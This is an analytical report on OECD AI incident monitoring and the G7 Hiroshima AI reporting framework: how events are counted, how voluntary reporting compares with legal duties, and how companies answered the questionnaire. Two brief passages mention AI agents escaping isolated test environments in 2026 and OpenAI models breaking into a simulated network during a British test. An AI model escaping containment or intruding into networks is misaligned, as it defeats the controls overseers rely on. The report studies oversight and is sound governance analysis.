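Other events appear more than once. AIM adds articles to an entry for four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to become a separate event. This seems to have happened after a Waymo car blocked emergency vehicles during a mass shooting in Austin. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Impedes Emergency Response and Is Shot at During Austin Shootings* (2026) recorded the event in March 2026. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) apparently describes the same obstruction, but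 dates from late April, after city officials had called a meeting about it.

AIM also makes the opposite error of combining separate events. On 1 December 2026 it merged a cyberattack on the Canadian government with a British test in which OpenAI models broke into a network, and it classed the combined event as an incident although the test network was simulated. The Canadian attack also appears to have its own entry that day. Another entry from that day classes a forecast that AI could cause a global collapse in asset prices as a hazard, so the total includes predictions as well as actual failures.

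Even careful human reviewers have to choose what to count as one event. The AI Incident Database (2026) groups 13 of Waymo's construction-zone events from April and May into a single record, but another database could reasonably list them separately.

Trends are also hard to interpret. The OECD's overview refers to an "exponential increase" in incidents, while AIM's front page notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if coverage of AI has grown faster than coverage of its failures. AIM also changed its method in November 2024. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, it previously used older machine-learning techniques, including a score for how negative an article's first five sentences were. The OECD has been reclassifying older entries with the new method, but until it finishes, a rise across that date may partly reflect the change.

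In February 2026 the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted media reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and compared how each theme's share of coverage had changed. A government could use the comparison to see which risks are gaining public attention, but not to estimate how often those risks cause harm.

Reports from people with direct knowledge could fill some of the gaps. The OECD promised to let outsiders submit incidents to AIM, partly to test the 29 criteria in practice, and *From deepfake scams to biased AI* repeated the promise. The submission process was still in development in September 2025. In early December 2026, AIM's front page still described it as an automated media monitor in beta and showed no submission form. Open submissions do not appear to have begun, almost two years after GPAI approved the format.

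### Voluntary reports and legal duties

The OECD designed the format for both voluntary and mandatory reporting but cannot require anyone to use it. The EU and some US states have imposed their own reporting requirements.

| | OECD format | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power |
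| What they report | Incidents and hazards | Serious incidents | "Critical safety incidents" |
| Deadline | None | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious infrastructure disruption | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| What follows | Nothing required | The provider investigates and takes corrective action | The state publishes anonymised summaries |

The OECD paper and the AI Act define a serious incident in similar terms because the OECD aligned its wording with the draft Act. They differ mainly on rights. The EU definition covers any infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, while the OECD requires the breach to be serious. But the EU reporting duty does not cover hazards, so it would not apply to an event like the one on Route 101, which harmed nobody. The OECD format is better suited to near misses, which can reveal a fault before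 it injures someone.

California's governor signed the state's law in September 2025, and New York followed in December with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Both laws concern the most powerful AI models and would not cover a robotaxi. Researchers have proposed broader systems. Dixon and Frase, for example, argued in 2024 that the United States should combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that the research literature generally supports incident reporting but contains proposals with conflicting designs and goals. A regulator enforcing the law needs evidence and the names of companies, while one trying to learn from mistakes may get more candid reports by promising confidentiality.

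US vehicle safety law shows what a legal duty to report can add. Carmakers must report safety defects to the federal road safety agency, and Waymo's recall filing in June documented the 13 events that the AI Incident Database later grouped together. AIM's entry on the recall, drawn from news articles, mentions only "multiple incidents" in Arizona and California. The November incursions happened despite the filing, but California's regulator could respond by restricting Waymo's permit and demanding proof of a fix.

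The main objection to the OECD's approach is that people learn little from voluntary reports without investigation or follow-up. The companies that know most about a failure have reasons not to report it, and an outsider usually cannot see the system's logs. The form has optional fields for the role of the training data and the model, but a submitter without access to either can only guess. Nobody has to check the answers or find out whether the company solved the problem.

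Perset and colleagues define the format's purpose more narrowly. It specifies what data a report should contain, complements national reporting rules, and leaves governments to decide how to respond. They state that it gives no guidance on preventive or corrective action, and accept that authorities may want more information from organisations with privileged access. They also argue that agreeing on a format before countries build their own systems is cheaper than reconciling those systems later.

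That is a reasonable division of labour, since the OECD has no power to inspect a company or order a recall. But a common format is useful only if authorities collect reports in it, and the argument about cost weakens as the EU and US states write their own rules. No government appears to have adopted the format for national reporting. A national contact point added an entry on it, the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025), to the OECD's policy database in July 2025, but the entry summarises the OECD paper and is not evidence that any country uses the format.

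## Company reports under the Hiroshima code of conduct

Under the Hiroshima reporting framework, organisations that develop or use advanced AI complete a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes their answers. Unlike the OECD's incident reporting scheme, also from early 2025, the framework covers what companies do before something goes wrong.

### The G7 code and the request to the OECD

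The questionnaire follows the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 governments began at their May 2023 summit in Japan in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. They issued the code that October as a voluntary set of 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI systems. It builds on the OECD's AI Principles.

| Subject | Actions, with their numbers in the code |
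|---|---|
| Managing risk | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life (1); deal with vulnerabilities and misuse after release (2) |
| Openness | Publish what systems can and cannot do (3); share information about incidents (4); disclose risk management policies (5) |
| Security and data | Guard against cyberattacks, theft and insiders (6); protect personal data and intellectual property (11) |
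| AI-generated content | Develop watermarks or other means of identifying it, where feasible (7) |
| Research and standards | Give priority to safety research (8); help develop international technical standards (10) |
| Public benefit | Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education (9) |

The G7 issued the code without a way to check who followed it. Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, made adoption of the code a priority, and the G7 committed to monitoring it in the Trento Declaration of 15 March. The OECD was a natural choice to do this because the code drew on its Principles. It prepared the questions for companies with a task force of 17 organisations, listed in its paper *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were all members, so they helped decide what the G7 would ask companies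 like them.

The OECD tested a draft reporting framework between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries, including technology companies, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit AI. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) says the OECD then planned to compare the draft with other reporting schemes to avoid duplication, look for ways to streamline the text, build an online form and create a brand for participants. The first two plans suggest that companies had found the draft long and too similar to reporting they already did. The feedback came from the organisations completing the form, and nobody appears to have tested whether customers or regulators could use the answers.

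### What participants have to do

The OECD launched the framework with the French government on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris AI Action Summit. According to the OECD, thirteen companies had already pledged to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first reports were due by 15 April, and organisations could report at any time after that.

Organisations are eligible if they are based in an OECD or GPAI member country, or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the Recommendation on AI. Chinese developers therefore cannot take part. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that this also excludes organisations from up to 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. The technical requirement is much less restrictive, because the OECD defines "advanced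 AI systems" here as broadly as AI systems in general. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea was one of the first participants.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the original questionnaire, has 39 questions in seven sections. They cover identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. The questions vary widely in how precise an answer they invite:

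- "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?"
- "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?"
- Does the organisation give priority to AI projects that support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals?

Participants must answer every question and attest that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that the organisation is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but they do not verify the substance of the answers. The OECD can remove a participant that gives false information or acts inconsistently with its report. Since OECD staff do not look for such cases, someone outside the OECD would probably have to find them.

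Participants must also report again at least every 12 months or risk removal. The OECD has not applied this rule strictly. By 30 November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had passed the limit without reporting again, but the OECD still displayed their old reports.

### One question, two developers

The questionnaire begins with how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, including "unreasonable" ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both published answers on 15 April 2025.

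OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company scores its models' capabilities. A model that scores "High" must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that scores "Critical" must have them before development continues. OpenAI also rates risks by likelihood and impact and classifies them as acceptable, in need of mitigation or unacceptable. The report lists eight areas of concern, including model misuse, help with biological or cyber attacks, privacy and bias.

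One answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a single sentence referring readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices. Anthropic explains there that it adds security and deployment safeguards when models reach certain capability thresholds.

Read closely, the two answers show that both OpenAI and Anthropic tie safeguards to what a model can do. They do not show whether the companies use the same thresholds, because OpenAI does not define "High" or "Critical" in its answer and Anthropic gives no thresholds. Anthropic's shorter answer does not mean it is less open, since its hub may have more detail than OpenAI's answer. But Anthropic updates the hub with each model release, so someone who follows the reference a year later may find a different policy from the one in force when the company reported.

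Both developers answered "yes" to the only yes-or-no question, which was whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. These answers can be compared directly, but they do not show which incidents the companies studied or whether they changed anything as a result.

### What researchers learned from the first round

In September 2025, the OECD published its own analysis of the first 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito. According to an OECD summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of testing for them. Watermarking and similar tools remained uncommon, and larger firms ran most of the trials. Companies that sell AI to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which the public does not normally see.

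All of this evidence came from the companies' own answers, so it shows only what developers say they do. The OECD (2025) went further when it announced the study, crediting leading developers with "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". Its summary also describes investment in AI safety as growing, which is hard to establish from a single round of reports. Some of the practices may result more from legislation than from the G7 code. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, notes how much companies emphasize EU law as an influence on their AI governance.

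*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews in April and May 2025 with staff at 11 of the first 19 participants. Most of the interviewees had written their company's report. Seven of the companies were Japanese and four were American. All 11 were large, so the interviews leave out smaller firms, for which reporting was probably hardest. Anthropic did not take part in the interviews.

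The interviewees had five audiences in mind: international bodies, national policymakers, business partners, the general public and their own colleagues. Many found some questions unclear or did not know how much detail to give. Those whose companies both developed and used AI were unsure which role to write about. Several people at Japanese companies had found it hard to explain the exercise to other departments and co-ordinate their answers. Many interviewees valued the co-operation that resulted, however.

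Bogen and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution with the Center for Democracy and Technology, looked beyond the participants. They read 24 reports, conducted interviews and received 110 survey responses. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey results do not represent the whole AI field. Even in this group, which was probably more interested in AI governance than most, about half knew of the framework but not its details.

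In the list compiled by Bogen and colleagues, the shortest report is 9 pages and the longest, Microsoft's, is 60. OpenAI's is 30 pages and Anthropic's is 10. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Most did not clearly separate measures in use from trials or plans, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues also observed that some developers with the most capacity to explain themselves gave less detail and relied on documents they had already published.

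Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had joined Amazon Web Services by the time it was published. These ties are a reason to be cautious about the study's favourable view of the framework's value. They matter less for its findings on vague answers, which are unflattering to the same companies.

The three studies use different totals because organisations kept submitting reports. Nineteen reports were online by 23 April 2025, and TELUS Digital added the 20th in May. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA brought the total to 24 by mid-November, and Infosys added the 25th on 29 December. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* overview gives 25 as the number of reports analysed in the September study, but five of those reports did not exist in September.

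Meta and Mistral AI did not report in 2025, although both had helped to develop the questions. xAI, which makes the Grok models, did not report either. Amazon reported on 31 October, more than six months after the deadline for the round it had pledged to join. A company that does not report does not have to explain why, so readers cannot tell whether it has weak safeguards or prefers not to publish details of its safeguards.

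### Is unverified reporting worth having?

Supporters of the framework can point to its range of participants, which included telecommunications companies, consultants and a school. They could all take part because the questions were open and each organisation could decide what was relevant. A stricter form might have attracted only the largest developers, or put them off too.

The reported benefits inside companies are plausible. To answer the framework's 39 questions, lawyers, engineers and managers have to agree on who is responsible for what, and they may find responsibilities that nobody has been assigned. But the evidence is testimony from organisations that chose to participate. Bogen and colleagues asked survey participants whether reporting had helped change internal policy, but did not publish a count of the answers. Neither they nor Ema and colleagues name a company that changed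 a safety practice because of the framework.

Business groups have supported comparison in principle. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) describes the aim as making measures against risk transparent and comparable, and spreading good practice. Salesforce argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that reporting can also reduce the fragmentation of AI governance.

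Companies became much less keen on comparison when Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking of reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, and some participants objected strongly. Their concern was reasonable, because a single score could rank 60 pages of reassuring prose above a short, honest account of a weakness, and companies would soon learn to write for the score. But transparency can bring a competitive advantage only if customers can tell good practice from bad. Readers could do this without a ranking if companies gave specific facts, such as who tested a model and what they found.

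### What version 2.0 fixes

The OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, intended particularly to suit smaller firms (OECD, 2026). It had tested the new version with organisations from seven countries. Participants now begin by stating whether they develop models, build applications on them or deploy AI systems, and the OECD indicates which questions are meant for each role. Deployers could already report under the first version, but many of its questions about training data and model development did not apply to them.

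The other main change is that many questions now start with tick boxes, followed by space for an explanation. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the question on classifying risks has five options, one of which is defining dangerous levels of capability that trigger extra safeguards. A follow-up question covers how the organisation decides when a severe risk becomes unreasonable. If OpenAI and Anthropic both ticked the box on capability levels, a reader would see at once that both define them, which took some work to find out in 2025. The explanations could still differ as much as before, because the form's opening instructions don't require answers to make sense without their links.

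The tick boxes have already made the answers easier to count than the free text of 2025, which would have required much more interpretation. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy AI agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 20 of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks of agents. Eight described assessing the whole system around an agent, including the tools and data it can reach.

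Version 2.0 addresses much of the criticism about unclear questions and some of that about comparability. It does less to clarify who the reports are for. Ema and colleagues had proposed that each organisation name its intended readers at the start, but the new form opens with the organisation's role and size instead.

The lack of verification remains the most serious weakness. The OECD states beside the published reports that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them. Participants can now tick a box for independent testing by outside experts and indicate whether a national AI safety institute was involved. This gives readers something to follow up, but a tick does not show who did the testing or what they found. The new form also has a box for isolated test environments. A company could tick it in good faith and still have an AI agent escape, as happened with agents in test environments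 in 2026.

### Who has kept the new pledge

The OECD (2026) announced at the launch of version 2.0 that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report. Of the 55 named on its list, 20 had reported by 30 November 2026, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and the Canadian developer Cohere. Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Capgemini were among the 35 that had not. By contrast, 12 of the 13 companies that pledged in the first round had published reports by 23 April 2025, less than three months after that round's launch.

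Other organisations, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi, reported without appearing on the list. In total, 35 organisations had reported under version 2.0 by the end of November, 19 of them for the first time. Ten were French, including RATP, which runs the Paris metro, whereas no French organisation had reported in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, so government encouragement may have mattered as much as the simpler form. Similarly, organisations from Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, had submitted nine of the first 24 reports.

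The pledges had no deadline, but the OECD encouraged organisations to report by 1 September 2026 so it could include them in its next analysis. It has since extended the cut-off to 15 January 2027, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. Amazon and Mistral AI could still report by then. Meta and xAI are not on the list of pledges.
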